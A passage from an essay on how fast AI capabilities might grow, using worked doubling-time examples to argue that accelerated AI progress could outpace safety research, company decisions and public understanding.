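An AI company, a government or a rival cares about how much changes within a few years, and that can be enormous under every finite law in this section. The six-monthly loop, for example, went from 2 to more than three million in two years without a singularity. Even growth that isn't super-exponential could be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI research running ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of its curve, so that each year would bring a decade of progress.

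Suppose some ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do now, and automated research makes that growth ten times as fast. The ability would then double every 11 days and, if it hit no ceiling, grow ten-billion-fold in a year instead of tenfold. A company six months ahead of a rival would have about three times the rival's level at the present pace and about 100,000 times at the faster one.

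Ord warns that AI safety research, company decisions and public understanding might not keep pace if AI progress speeds up. Larger jumps in capability between successive systems would also leave fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately capable AI. These dangers depend on how fast AI improves relative to how fast people and institutions can respond.
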